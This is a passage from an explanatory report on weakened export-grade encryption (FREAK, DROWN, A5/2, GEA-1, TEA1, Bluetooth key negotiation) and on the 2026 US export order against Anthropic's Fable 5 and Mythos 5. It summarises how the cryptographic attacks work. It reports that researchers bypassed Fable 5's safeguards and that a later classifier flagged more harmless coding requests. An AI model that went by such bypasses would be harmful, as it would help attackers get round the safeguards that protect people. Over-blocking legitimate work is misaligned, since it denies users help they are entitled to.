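Programmers would probably have made similar mistakes without any export rule. Beurdouche and colleagues found serious flaws in six of the eight TLS libraries they tested, and several had nothing to do with export-grade encryption. Java's library, for example, let an attacker impersonate any website by leaving messages out. The attacker didn't need to factor a key, and the data then travelled unencrypted, so for users of Java programs this flaw was worse than FREAK. Java's server code wrongly accepted 46 of the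 94 faulty message sequences. A browser-side test of another library, GnuTLS, found no errors in 83 sequences, so the mistakes were avoidable. TLS already had many options for reasons unrelated to export, which most programmers were handling badly, and the export rule added several more.

Ordinary strong encryption was also becoming easier to break. Many servers in 2015 used Diffie-Hellman with 1,024-bit primes, which no export rule had required, and shared those primes just as widely. Adrian and colleagues estimated that hardware costing roughly $13 million could prepare an attack on one such prime each year. Preparing an attack on the most common prime would have let an eavesdropper decrypt connections to 17.9 percent of the popular HTTPS sites without altering the negotiation, about twice the share vulnerable to Logjam. Leaked NSA documents are consistent with the agency having already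 done something like this to read virtual private network traffic, although Adrian and colleagues stress that other explanations are possible.

The main difference is who could carry out the attack. Breaking a 1,024-bit prime was plausibly within reach of a few governments, while a 512-bit RSA key cost $75 to break. The export rule's added effect was therefore probably to let criminals and hobbyists carry out attacks that would otherwise have needed the resources of a state.

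The rule is also only partly responsible for how long the weak option lasted. The 512-bit prime that 82 percent of the vulnerable popular sites shared first appeared in Apache in 2005, five years after companies became free to export stronger encryption. OpenSSL's developers meant to disable SSLv2 by default in 2010 and removed its ciphers from the list that a server offers, but they left the protocol's code in place. Some administrators explicitly turned off the export-grade ciphers, but because of another bug, which the developers fixed in January 2016, their servers would still use one if the client asked for it.

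## Weakened ciphers hidden in phones and radios

The weakness of export browsers was public knowledge in the 1990s, but people who relied on mobile phones or emergency radios had no such information about their ciphers, which the designers kept secret. Two of these ciphers had keys that looked much stronger than they were. Export restrictions, this time mostly European, again seem to have been the reason.

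### A5/2 and the shared key

The first networks for GSM, the second-generation mobile phone system, opened in Europe in the early 1990s. GSM's original cipher, A5/1, encrypted calls between the phone and the base station. Barkan, Biham and Keller write in *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* that export restrictions applied to A5/1. So when GSM spread beyond Europe, its designers produced a weakened cipher, A5/2, that they could export. They disclosed the designs of both ciphers only to people who needed them and had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

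In 1999, Marc Briceno reverse-engineered both ciphers from an ordinary phone, and other researchers broke A5/2 immediately. That attack worked only if the attacker already knew what the phone had sent at two moments about six seconds apart, which Barkan and colleagues considered unrealistic. Their attack needed only a few dozen milliseconds of an encrypted call. After a few hours of one-time preparation, a personal computer could find the key in less than a second.

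A5/2 also endangered calls in countries whose networks did not use it, because phones there still supported it and used the same key for A5/2 and A5/1. The SIM card makes this key by combining a random number from the network with a long-term secret, regardless of which cipher will be used. An attacker with a fake base station could pass on the real network's random number, tell the phone to encrypt with A5/2, work out the key from the phone's reply, and use it to decrypt the A5/1 call. The phone could not check whether a base station was genuine, and the network was unlikely to notice the delay because the standard gave phones 12 seconds to answer.

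Calls that had already ended were also at risk. An attacker could record an A5/1 call and, even years later, send the phone the random number used for that call to make it produce the same key again.

Network operators could not protect their customers by refusing A5/2, because the attacker only needed the phone to support it. GSM added a better cipher, A5/3, with a published design in 2002, but its key came from the same calculation as the older ciphers' keys, so breaking A5/2 could also reveal the A5/3 key. Barkan and colleagues suggested making the A5/3 keys unrelated to the older ones. The DROWN attack later exploited a similar mistake on the web.

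A5/1 was itself not very strong. Barkan and colleagues also described a way to break it by listening alone, which they thought a medium-sized organisation could manage, but the preparation would have occupied about 900 to 2,800 personal computers for a year. With A5/2, an attacker needed only a few hours of preparation on one computer and a fake base station, which was cheap to build. After the first version of the paper appeared, the GSM Association, the industry's trade body, started working to remove A5/2 from phones.

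### GEA-1's missing 24 bits

GPRS, which gave many people their first mobile internet connection in the early 2000s, ran on GSM networks but had its own ciphers. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed the first of them, GEA-1, in 1998. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) reports that ETSI required that the algorithm "should be generally exportable taking into account current export restrictions". ETSI did not specify how weak the cipher had to be to meet this requirement. GEA-1's key was 64 bits long.

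GEA-1 had no stronger counterpart at first, so Europeans got the same cipher as everyone else. Similarly, some American software companies sold a single version weak enough to export.

Beierle and colleagues obtained the design from an anonymous source. The cipher has three registers, small blocks of memory that hold 31, 32 and 33 bits, and fills them from a 64-bit value derived from the key. The first and third registers together can start in only 2^40 different states, although they hold 64 bits and should allow close to 2^64. An attacker can search those states and look up the remaining register in a table prepared beforehand. The search and lookup took 25 minutes per key on a cluster with four 64-core processors.

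To test whether the weakness could be accidental, the researchers generated a million random alternatives for the two registers. None lost more than 9 bits of strength, whereas GEA-1 lost 24. They concluded that the designers had very probably hidden the weakness on purpose. In *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, Amzaleg and Dinur also presume that it was intentional.

The evidence that export rules were the reason for GEA-1's weakness is circumstantial but strong. ETSI had required the cipher to be exportable, and 40 bits was a familiar limit. A French decree of 1998, for example, let people use and import encryption without authorisation if it took no more than 2^40 trials to break. The decree does not fully explain the weakness, because it separately exempted ordinary mobile phones whatever their strength, although companies still needed authorisation to export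 base stations. GEA-2 followed about a year later, and Charles Brookson wrote in 2001 that easier export controls had allowed the improvement. GEA-2 has no comparable flaw. Beierle and colleagues could still break it in principle, but their attack needed much more known data, and they estimated that it would take four months on their cluster.

By 2021, hardly anyone used GEA-1 deliberately. In a survey of 100 operators, 58 preferred the stronger GEA-3, 38 preferred no encryption, four preferred GEA-2 and none preferred GEA-1. ETSI had prohibited GEA-1 in phones in 2013, but all six phones that the researchers tested, which dated from 2016 to 2018, still accepted it. If the operator still relied on GSM's original authentication, an attacker could record a GEA-3 session and later use a fake base station to make the phone reuse that session's key with GEA-1, as with A5/2.

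The industry did not dispute the findings. The GSM Association alerted phone and chip makers, and certification tests began checking that new phones rejected GEA-1. Ruhr University Bochum (2021) reported that ETSI had decided future phones should drop GEA-2 as well.

### TEA1 and who was allowed something better

TETRA is a European radio standard from the mid-1990s. Police forces, armies, railways and power companies in more than 100 countries use it. It originally had four ciphers, all with 80-bit keys, and customers could not choose freely among them. ETSI intended TEA2 for European emergency services and TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere. TEA1 and TEA4 were for general use, but hardly anyone adopted TEA4.

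The weaker tier therefore went to unvetted customers as well as foreign ones. A European pipeline operator could not buy TEA2 either, because it was not an emergency service. Some foreign police and military forces also ended up with TEA1. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's TETRA committee, told the journalist Kim Zetter that this happened partly because some western European companies could not get permission to sell TEA3 abroad, so their customers had to take TEA1 (Zetter, in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*).

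Researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted the secret ciphers from a Motorola radio. In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) found that one of them, TEA1, compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, 256 times fewer than a 40-bit key allows, and one graphics card tried them all in 52 seconds. An attacker could decrypt live or recorded traffic and forge messages. Radios using TEA1 carry commands for pipelines, railways and electricity grids, so forged messages could do more damage than eavesdropping.

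Midnight Blue went public on 24 July 2023 (Crypto Museum, *TETRA:BURST*, 2023) and called the compression a backdoor. ETSI (2023) rejected the word in a statement the same day, saying that export control regulations "determine the strength of the encryption" and that it had developed the security standards with national security agencies. Wouter Bokslag of Midnight Blue told Dark Reading that TEA1 used 80-bit keys like the other ciphers and that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever advertised it as weaker.

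Murgatroyd was more direct about the reason, telling Zetter that the key was 80 bits long, but "if it had 80 bits of entropy, it wouldn't be exportable". He joined after the cipher was designed, but his statement is still the clearest confirmation of an export motive for any of the secret ciphers.

He also thought 32 bits would probably have been enough 25 years earlier. This seems doubtful, because the $400 chip that Blaze and colleagues described in 1996 would have tried every 32-bit key in less than two and a half minutes. TEA1 was probably safer than this suggests only because few people knew how it worked.

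But quite a few people did know. ETSI's cryptographers had designed the cipher, and some of them worked for governments. The committee in charge of TETRA learned of the reduction when it received the algorithm. An ETSI spokeswoman said that manufacturers also knew and could have told their customers how to protect themselves. Murgatroyd argued that customers should have realised the ciphers were not equally secure, since there were several. Zetter pointed out to him that a manufacturer would only offer a power company the product it was allowed to buy, so the company might never hear of the other ciphers.

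Murgatroyd said he knew of no attacks on TETRA. This is weak evidence of safety, because someone who only listens to radio traffic leaves no trace.

### The 2025 findings

Organisations that needed more protection could add end-to-end encryption, a second layer between the two radios. Meijer and colleagues suggested this in 2023 as a likely remedy, but warned that they could not vouch for products they had been unable to examine. They later examined one and found another shortened key. According to iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms*, one version of the encryption used AES, a well-regarded public cipher, with a nominally 128-bit key that gave only 56 bits of strength.

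heise online's *Digital public authority radio* reports that export controls were apparently the reason again and that customers had not been clearly told. ETSI replied that its standard did not include the end-to-end encryption, which an industry association, the TCCA, had developed, according to *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*. That is a fair answer about who designed the scheme, but ETSI had endorsed it two years earlier to make up for the flaws in its own ciphers.

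Midnight Blue also found the A5/2 mistake in TETRA. The Hacker News (2025) reported that if a network supports several ciphers, they share one network key, so an attacker who recovers that key through TEA1 can decrypt or forge TEA2 or TEA3 traffic. The attacker needs all 80 bits of the key, not just the 32 that TEA1 keeps, but Meijer and colleagues had already shown that recovering a full key took seven minutes. An emergency service approved for a strong cipher could therefore lose its protection because the network also served radios with the weak one. How serious this is depends on how each network is set up.

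### Bluetooth's negotiable key

Every version of Bluetooth since 1.0, from 1999, has let two devices negotiate a key of between 1 and 16 bytes (8 to 128 bits). Bluetooth, which connects headphones, keyboards and other devices over short distances, had no secret cipher or separate export edition. The specification openly gives two reasons for the variable key length: it would make later security upgrades easier, and countries had different rules on encryption, including "export regulations and official attitudes towards privacy" (quoted in Antonioli's slides for *The KNOB is Broken*).

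Bluetooth devices negotiate the key length in messages that are neither encrypted nor authenticated. *The KNOB is Broken* (Antonioli, Tippenhauer and Rasmussen, 2019) showed that an attacker within radio range could alter these messages so that both devices agreed on a one-byte key, which has only 256 possible values. Unlike TLS, Bluetooth did not check afterwards whether anyone had tampered with the negotiation.

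The attack worked even in Bluetooth's strongest security mode. The researchers tested more than 14 chips and could shorten the key on all of them, though only to seven bytes on the chip in Apple's AirPods. A follow-up paper, *Low Entropy Key Negotiation Attacks on Bluetooth and Bluetooth Low Energy* (Antonioli, Tippenhauer and Rasmussen, 2019), showed that an attacker could also manipulate the key negotiation in the low-energy version of Bluetooth.

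Although the specification was public, people using Bluetooth could not see that their key was short. The chip handled the negotiation and reported to the phone or laptop only that encryption was on. The specification left it to "the application" to accept or reject a key length, but did not make clear whether this meant the chip or the device's software. In practice, neither rejected short keys, because the software could not see the length and the chip makers had followed the standard, which required them to support one-byte keys.

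### How long it took to find the weaknesses

| Weak option | Designed | Intended users | Others it exposed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/2 (secret) | By 1996 | Phone networks outside Europe | Users of A5/1, A5/3 and GPRS | Weak cipher 1999, shared key 2003 |
| GEA-1 (secret) | 1998 | All GPRS users | Users of GEA-3 | Partly 2011, fully 2021 |
| TEA1 (secret) | Early to mid-1990s | Commercial users worldwide | Users of TEA2 and TEA3 on mixed networks | Weak cipher 2023, shared key 2025 |
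| Short Bluetooth keys (public) | 1999 | Countries that restricted encryption | Bluetooth users generally | 2019 |

Bluetooth's published specification showed that it allowed one-byte keys, while the public did not know that the keys in GEA-1 and TEA1 were weak. Even so, it took 20 years for researchers to discover that an attacker could force the short Bluetooth key on people whose devices supported a longer one, nearly as long as the 23 years it took for the GEA-1 analysis to appear.

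Most of the delay for the secret ciphers came before independent researchers could see the designs. Cryptographers broke A5/2 as soon as Briceno published it. Meijer and colleagues thought TEA1's weakness would be evident to anyone who knew the algorithm. Nohl and Melette reverse-engineered GEA-1 in 2011 and broke it on stage in under 15 minutes, but they did not release the full design or the details of their attack. The first complete public analysis came ten years later.

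But publishing a standard does not guarantee that anyone will examine it closely. Researchers had paid little attention to Bluetooth's key-length negotiation, and the specification's security overview did not mention it. One of the most serious TETRA flaws, which affected all of its ciphers, went unnoticed in the public part of the standard for more than two decades. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secret ciphers discouraged people from studying TETRA at all. This is plausible, but the equipment was expensive and hard to obtain, which may also have discouraged them.

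The flaw found in the public standard in 2023 had nothing to do with the secret algorithms, but Murgatroyd was wrong to say the same of every other flaw found that year except TEA1. One of those flaws sometimes let an attacker posing as the network make a radio accept a session key of all zeros. Meijer and colleagues write that this danger became apparent only once they knew how the secret authentication algorithms worked.

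The publication dates are also weak evidence of when attackers found the weaknesses. After extracting TEA1, Meijer and colleagues learned that a team at Ruhr University Bochum had received the cipher from an anonymous source and noticed the same problem, but did not intend to publish it. An intelligence agency or criminal group that found the problem would have had even less reason to publish.

ETSI initially planned to keep TETRA's replacement ciphers secret too, which Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended. But within months, in November, ETSI (2023) announced that its committee had agreed unanimously, at a meeting that included governments and manufacturers, to publish all the ciphers that protect TETRA's radio link. Outside cryptographers could then examine TEA3, in which Midnight Blue had noticed an odd flaw in a substitution table. Until the reverse engineering, TEA3's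 users had relied on assurances from people with access to the secret design. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, which is devoted to TEA3, was among the first academic studies that followed.

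## How long removal took and what it cost

Most websites that accepted export-grade RSA stopped within a week of the FREAK announcement in March 2015. The other weak options took longer to remove. Phone makers were still selling phones with GEA-1 five years after ETSI banned it, and some owners of TETRA networks may have to replace their radios to get rid of TEA1.

### Web servers

According to the Black Hat slides, 36.7 percent of HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted export-grade RSA on 3 March 2015, when researchers announced FREAK. A week later, 6.5 percent did. There were about 14 million of these servers, so roughly four million dropped the option that week. In late March 2016, 1.8 percent still accepted export-grade RSA.

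The first week probably went so well because a few companies controlled most of the affected sites. *Attack of the week* (2015), a blog post about FREAK, reported that the vast majority seemed to be content delivery networks such as Akamai, which serve web pages for many other organisations. Akamai could protect all its customers by changing its own servers. For many of the sites that remained after the first week, each owner presumably had to act separately.

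Administrators then had to do much the same job twice more, after Logjam in May 2015 and DROWN in March 2016. David Adrian, the Logjam paper's lead author, told Threatpost (2016) that about 1 percent of servers still accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman in August 2016. The response to DROWN was much slower than the response to FREAK.

| Servers | On the day of the announcement | Later |
|---|---|---|
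| Trusted HTTPS, accepting export-grade RSA | 36.7% | 6.5% after 7 days, 1.8% after a year |
| Trusted HTTPS, vulnerable to DROWN | 22% | 16% after 25 days |
| Trusted HTTPS among the million most popular domains, vulnerable to DROWN | 25% | 15% after 25 days |
| All HTTPS, vulnerable to DROWN | 33% | 28% after 25 days |

Adrian explained that FREAK and Logjam were easy to fix because administrators only had to change a list of ciphers. For DROWN, they had to find old software that still accepted SSLv2, perhaps on a different server or in a different country. He also thought publicity had helped less with DROWN because the attack is so complicated.

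*Coming of Age* (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2018) analysed 319.3 billion connections that universities and research networks, mainly in North America, had recorded since 2012. These records show what people actually used, whereas scans show only what servers would accept. In 2012, more than a decade after Washington had relaxed the rules, browsers and other client programs still offered export-grade ciphers in 28 percent of connections. By 2018 this had fallen to 1 percent, and servers chose an export-grade cipher in only 677 of roughly ten billion connections that year.

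Even those 677 connections probably didn't need weak encryption. Some went to a university's monitoring servers and the rest involved a company's videoconferencing products. In both groups, the client had offered a stronger cipher but the server selected the weak one.

Servers can still accept weak encryption that is rarely used. Frost, Tian and colleagues (2019) noted that earlier studies had found DES in fewer than 1 percent of connections but had not necessarily shown how many servers would still accept it. Shadowserver's *LOW: SSL FREAK Report*, whose description dates from January 2024, still lists servers that accept export-grade RSA, although it rates the problem as low severity.

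### Standards, libraries and browsers

The standards ruled out export-grade encryption long before most servers dropped it. TLS 1.1, published in April 2006, banned export-grade ciphers in connections using that version, but let clients keep offering them to older servers. The ban had little effect at first, because 90 percent of connections still used TLS 1.0 in 2012, as Kotzias and colleagues found. SSLv2 was formally retired in 2011, but millions of servers still accepted it five years later. In August 2018, TLS 1.3 cut the list of cipher combinations from several hundred to five, none of them export-grade, but by then hardly anyone was using the weak ones.

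OpenSSL's developers fixed their part of the FREAK bug in January 2015, two months before the announcement. The discoverers' notice, reposted on Vulners, listed version 1.0.1k as safe. According to Vumetric's *CVE-2015-0204*, a Linux distributor's update for an older version of OpenSSL after DROWN switched off SSLv2 and the export-grade ciphers by default, but administrators could switch them back on. OpenSSL 1.1.0 removed the export-grade ciphers altogether in August 2016, more than sixteen years after American companies became free to export stronger ones.

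The main browsers had stopped offering export-grade ciphers by 2015, but their makers still had to fix the FREAK bug and, because of Logjam, reject short primes. By August 2016, browsers no longer accepted 512-bit primes, according to the Black Hat slides. Browser makers were also abandoning SSL 3, the 1996 version of the protocol, after attacks unrelated to export rules. Chrome stopped falling back to SSL 3 in November 2014, Opera in January 2015 and Firefox in March 2015. Safari dropped it entirely in September 2015.

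Updating the browser was not always enough, because other software on the computer could leave a user vulnerable. In the days after the FREAK announcement, the researchers' test website recorded 1.2 million page loads, of which 223,000, or 18 percent, came from vulnerable clients. That percentage is not a good estimate for the whole web, because the visitors were not a random sample and some loaded the page more than once. About 15,600 of the vulnerable clients identified themselves as Firefox, which did not have the bug. The researchers suspected programs that intercept a browser's encrypted connections, and confirmed this for Avast's antivirus software.

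### GEA-1 in new phones

Beierle and colleagues found GEA-1 in six phones, including two well-known models from 2018, the iPhone XR and the Samsung Galaxy S9. The six phones used chips from five manufacturers. Later models may also have included GEA-1, but the researchers tested none.

Nobody seems to have checked whether manufacturers were obeying the ban. The Global Certification Forum, the industry's certification programme, added two tests for the absence of GEA-1 only after the researchers reported the problem. The tests became available in January 2021, about eight years after the ban. They catch new models before sale, but a phone already in use keeps the cipher until its maker updates it or its owner replaces it.

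Removing GEA-2 also required changing the standard, which still obliged phones to support it. Beierle and colleagues expected this to take longer, because several parties usually have to agree to such a change.

### What TETRA operators have to do

TEA1 is much harder to remove than an export-grade cipher on a web server. A server can support both old and new ciphers and drop the old one when nobody needs it. Meijer and colleagues write that the owner of a TETRA network has to update or replace every device to change the cipher, and that there is no secure way to do this gradually. They expected the change to be infeasible in many cases.

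The original export restriction was also still hindering the repair. TEA2 and TEA3 were off limits to commercial users in July 2023, so many TEA1 users had nothing to switch to. Meijer and colleagues wanted ETSI to lift the restrictions on TEA2 so that TEA1 users could move to it.

ETSI recommended new ciphers, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, which it said it had released in October 2022. But Murgatroyd told Zetter that the revised standard came out that month and the ciphers became available around March 2023. He conceded that customers with existing equipment were not yet protected. When Zetter suggested that fixed products might take three or four years, Murgatroyd said he thought it would be quicker.

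Operators who could not change the cipher could add end-to-end encryption. For data, Meijer and colleagues also suggested a virtual private network or a separate device to encrypt traffic through the equipment's serial port. Midnight Blue advised operators who took none of these measures to treat TEA1 as equivalent to no encryption and adjust their working habits. For a talk in December 2023, Meijer and colleagues promised an update on the "vast amount" of work still to do on TETRA in critical infrastructure.

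### What the clean-up cost

None of these studies estimates the total cost of the clean-up. Meijer and colleagues, who describe the replacement of radios in the most detail, give no prices. Beierle and colleagues cite a budget for creating GEA-1, which took six organisations 429 working days, but not for removing it. A reliable total would need the number of affected devices, the hours people spent on them and the price of replacements. We can still say which parts of the work were probably expensive.

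Affected systems were easy to find on the web because anyone can scan public servers and see what they accept. The FREAK researchers used such scans to publish a list of vulnerable sites, and contacted Akamai, Facebook, the FBI and many banks directly. TETRA had no equivalent list. Dutch guidelines normally give owners of vulnerable hardware six months before researchers publish, but Midnight Blue took more than a year and a half, partly because it tried to identify and reach as many owners as possible. It then published partly to alert the owners it had not found. The whole project took over two and a half years and received European Commission funding through a Dutch foundation, so European taxpayers helped pay to uncover a weakness added to satisfy export controls.

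Patching a web server usually meant changing a setting or installing an update, a small job that operators had to do on millions of servers. Radios were harder to fix. Manufacturers developed firmware patches for some of the other TETRA flaws, but Meijer and colleagues warned that not all models would receive them, and that a network would remain vulnerable to one of those flaws until its owner had updated or replaced every affected radio.

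Replacing hardware was probably the largest expense per user, though no figures confirm this. Zetter pointed out to Murgatroyd that infrastructure operators have historically lacked the money even for end-to-end encryption. An operator that cannot afford this second layer of encryption is unlikely to replace all its radios at once. The cost of replacing phones was mostly hidden because people buy new ones anyway.

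Website owners had kept weak encryption for visitors with old browsers, and browser makers worried that people would switch to a competitor if their browser refused to open a website that the competitor's would open. For export-grade encryption, these fears were mostly unfounded by 2015. Akamai and Facebook turned it off within days, and the 677 connections from 2018 suggest that almost nobody still depended on it. Administrators could probably have removed it years earlier with very little disruption.

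After researchers drew attention to export-grade ciphers, the ciphers disappeared faster than some outdated encryption that companies had adopted without any export rule requiring it. In 2018, clients still offered triple DES, a slow cipher based on DES, in more than 69 percent of connections, and almost a quarter of servers still accepted SSL 3. The comparison is not entirely fair, since triple DES is far harder to break and a few old servers still needed it. But it suggests that most of the delay in removing export-grade encryption came from the fifteen years in which hardly anyone looked for it.

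### What made removal slow

Automatic updates made a large difference. Kotzias and colleagues identified client programs by the pattern of options they offered, and found that programs whose pattern had not changed in more than 1,200 days accounted for over a fifth of the connections they could examine this way. Most of these programs had probably not been updated since 2014. Printers, smart light bulbs and cheap phones are especially likely to keep old encryption, because many manufacturers provide no security updates after selling them.

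Removal was also slower where nobody had a list of what needed fixing. One forgotten mail server that shared a website's key was enough to expose the website to DROWN. TEA1 users who did not know that their cipher was weak could have had a complete list of their radios and still not known that they needed to replace any.

Having one organisation that could order the change also helped. Akamai could change its own servers, whereas ETSI could ban GEA-1 but relied on chip and phone makers to remove it. An organisation without direct control can still speed up removal if it can withhold something that others need. For example, the payment card industry's security standard, which applies to any business that processes card payments, banned SSL in June 2016 and required TLS 1.1 or later from June 2018.

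These explanations rest on a handful of cases, and the three problems usually occurred together. TETRA had all three, along with expensive equipment and restrictions on who could have the better ciphers, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Comparing FREAK with DROWN is somewhat more informative, because both involved web servers and were announced only a year apart.

### Exposure and known attacks

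Nearly all of this evidence shows only that an attack was possible, and there is very little evidence that anyone outside a research team carried one out. Adrian, giving an informed opinion rather than a measurement, told Threatpost in 2016 that attackers had probably not exploited FREAK, Logjam or DROWN, though governments may have used FREAK.

Records of internet traffic cannot settle the question either. Kotzias and colleagues collected theirs near the clients, where a connection under attack by FREAK or Logjam looks like an ordinary request for strong encryption, because the attacker changes the request further along the route. Records collected near the servers might have shown unexpected requests for export-grade ciphers, but the study had no such records.

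ETSI said in July 2023 that it knew of no attacks on working TETRA networks. Midnight Blue agreed that there was no hard evidence of anyone exploiting the flaws, though it mentioned some indications that people had tried to intercept TETRA systems. The lack of known victims is less reassuring for TEA1 than for FREAK, because eavesdropping leaves no trace, while FREAK required the attacker to interfere with the connection.

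Midnight Blue ran its TEA1 attack on a consumer laptop from 1998 to answer the claim that 32 bits might have been enough in the 1990s. Anyone who knew the cipher could therefore have broken it with ordinary equipment for about 25 years before the public found out. Replacing TEA1 now cannot protect messages already recorded.

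## Rules on who may use the strongest AI models

US export rules in the 1990s limited how strong encryption could be in software sold abroad. US measures on AI in 2025 and 2026 mostly governed who could have a strong model or the chips to train one. Anthropic created Fable 5, the clearest example of a weaker tier, on its own initiative, and the June 2026 order barred foreigners from using both it and the stronger version.

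### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to export advanced AI chips or the unpublished weights of the most advanced models to any country. (The bureau succeeded the Bureau of Export Administration, which relaxed the encryption rules in 2000.) The rule treated three groups of countries differently.

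- Companies based in 18 allied countries and territories, such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy the chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- Applications for China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau would normally fail.
- All other countries could import limited amounts of computing power, and more if a data-centre operator passed a security review.

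The rule capped what an approved operator could install in any one of these other countries. The cap was to rise every quarter until early 2027, when it would have reached eight times its original level. The bureau set these limits so that data centres there would be about 12 months, or one generation, behind those needed to train the most advanced models.

This is probably the closest the US government came to prescribing a weaker tier for foreigners. But it limited which models other countries could train, not which ones they could use. It also allowed for progress, unlike the fixed 40-bit limit on encryption.

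The rule placed no new restrictions on hosted models, so a company in Brazil could still have used the best American model over the internet. The bureau was more worried about stolen weights, which a thief could immediately copy and send anywhere in the world. The rule also exempted open-weight models, so its control on weights covered only those that developers were already trying to keep secret. The control mattered mainly when developers wanted to store those weights in data centres abroad.

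Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. The bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

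### The 18 days in June

Anthropic restricted access to its strongest models before the government ordered it to. In April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave an earlier version of Mythos only to selected companies and agencies so they could fix flaws in their own software (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Everyone else could use Fable 5, which had much stricter safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

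The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. In it, Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person can be someone living in the United States who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

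Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone. Americans had ended up with weaker encryption for much the same reason when Netscape limited its downloadable browser to 40-bit keys. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

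On 26 June, Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5. Anthropic could supply it to listed American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list at any time. For four days, the listed organisations could use Mythos 5 while the public could not use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. This makes sense if the government trusted those organisations more than it trusted Anthropic's filters.

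Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic also promised to give government testers more early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. Export licensing gave officials similar insight into commercial encryption products in the 1990s.

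Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US organisations, and Anthropic was discussing with the US government which others could have it. The European Union was offered access to Mythos in early June but lost it within days. On 1 July it still hoped to get access through Glasswing, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The US government thus kept a say in who got the stronger model even after it dropped the licence requirement.

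Fable 5 also came back slightly weaker. During the shutdown, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocked the reported way around the safeguards in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and it applied to everyone, including Americans. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had cited appropriate safeguards as a reason for relaxing the controls, so the classifier may well have been one of the conditions for Fable 5's return. If so, the outcome resembles that of the 1990s, when major encryption vendors tended to sell a single weak version to everyone.

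### Two accounts of the trigger

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was and how Anthropic had responded.

The government gave no public evidence for its view. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) takes the government's account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed White House official called the controls "a last resort" and said officials had first spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate.

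Anthropic said on 12 June that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. By its account, the bypass revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It later tested other models on the most serious result in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one vulnerability. Every model it tested could reproduce the result, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

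If Anthropic is right, the order did little to reduce the danger, because foreigners could get the same help from models it did not cover. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

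But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in playing down the problem. In its 12 June statement, it mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities, not the demonstration. The comparison does not show whether the same method could have unlocked something worse, although Anthropic says the reported technique gave access to no abilities unique to Mythos.

Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the two were still in court over it. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the capability was unique to these models, what criteria he would use to restore access, and whether he had first given the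 company the facts and a chance to fix the problem (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Outsiders need the answers to judge whether the order was justified.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company about a new licence requirement. These letters take effect immediately, without the public comment that regulations normally involve. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

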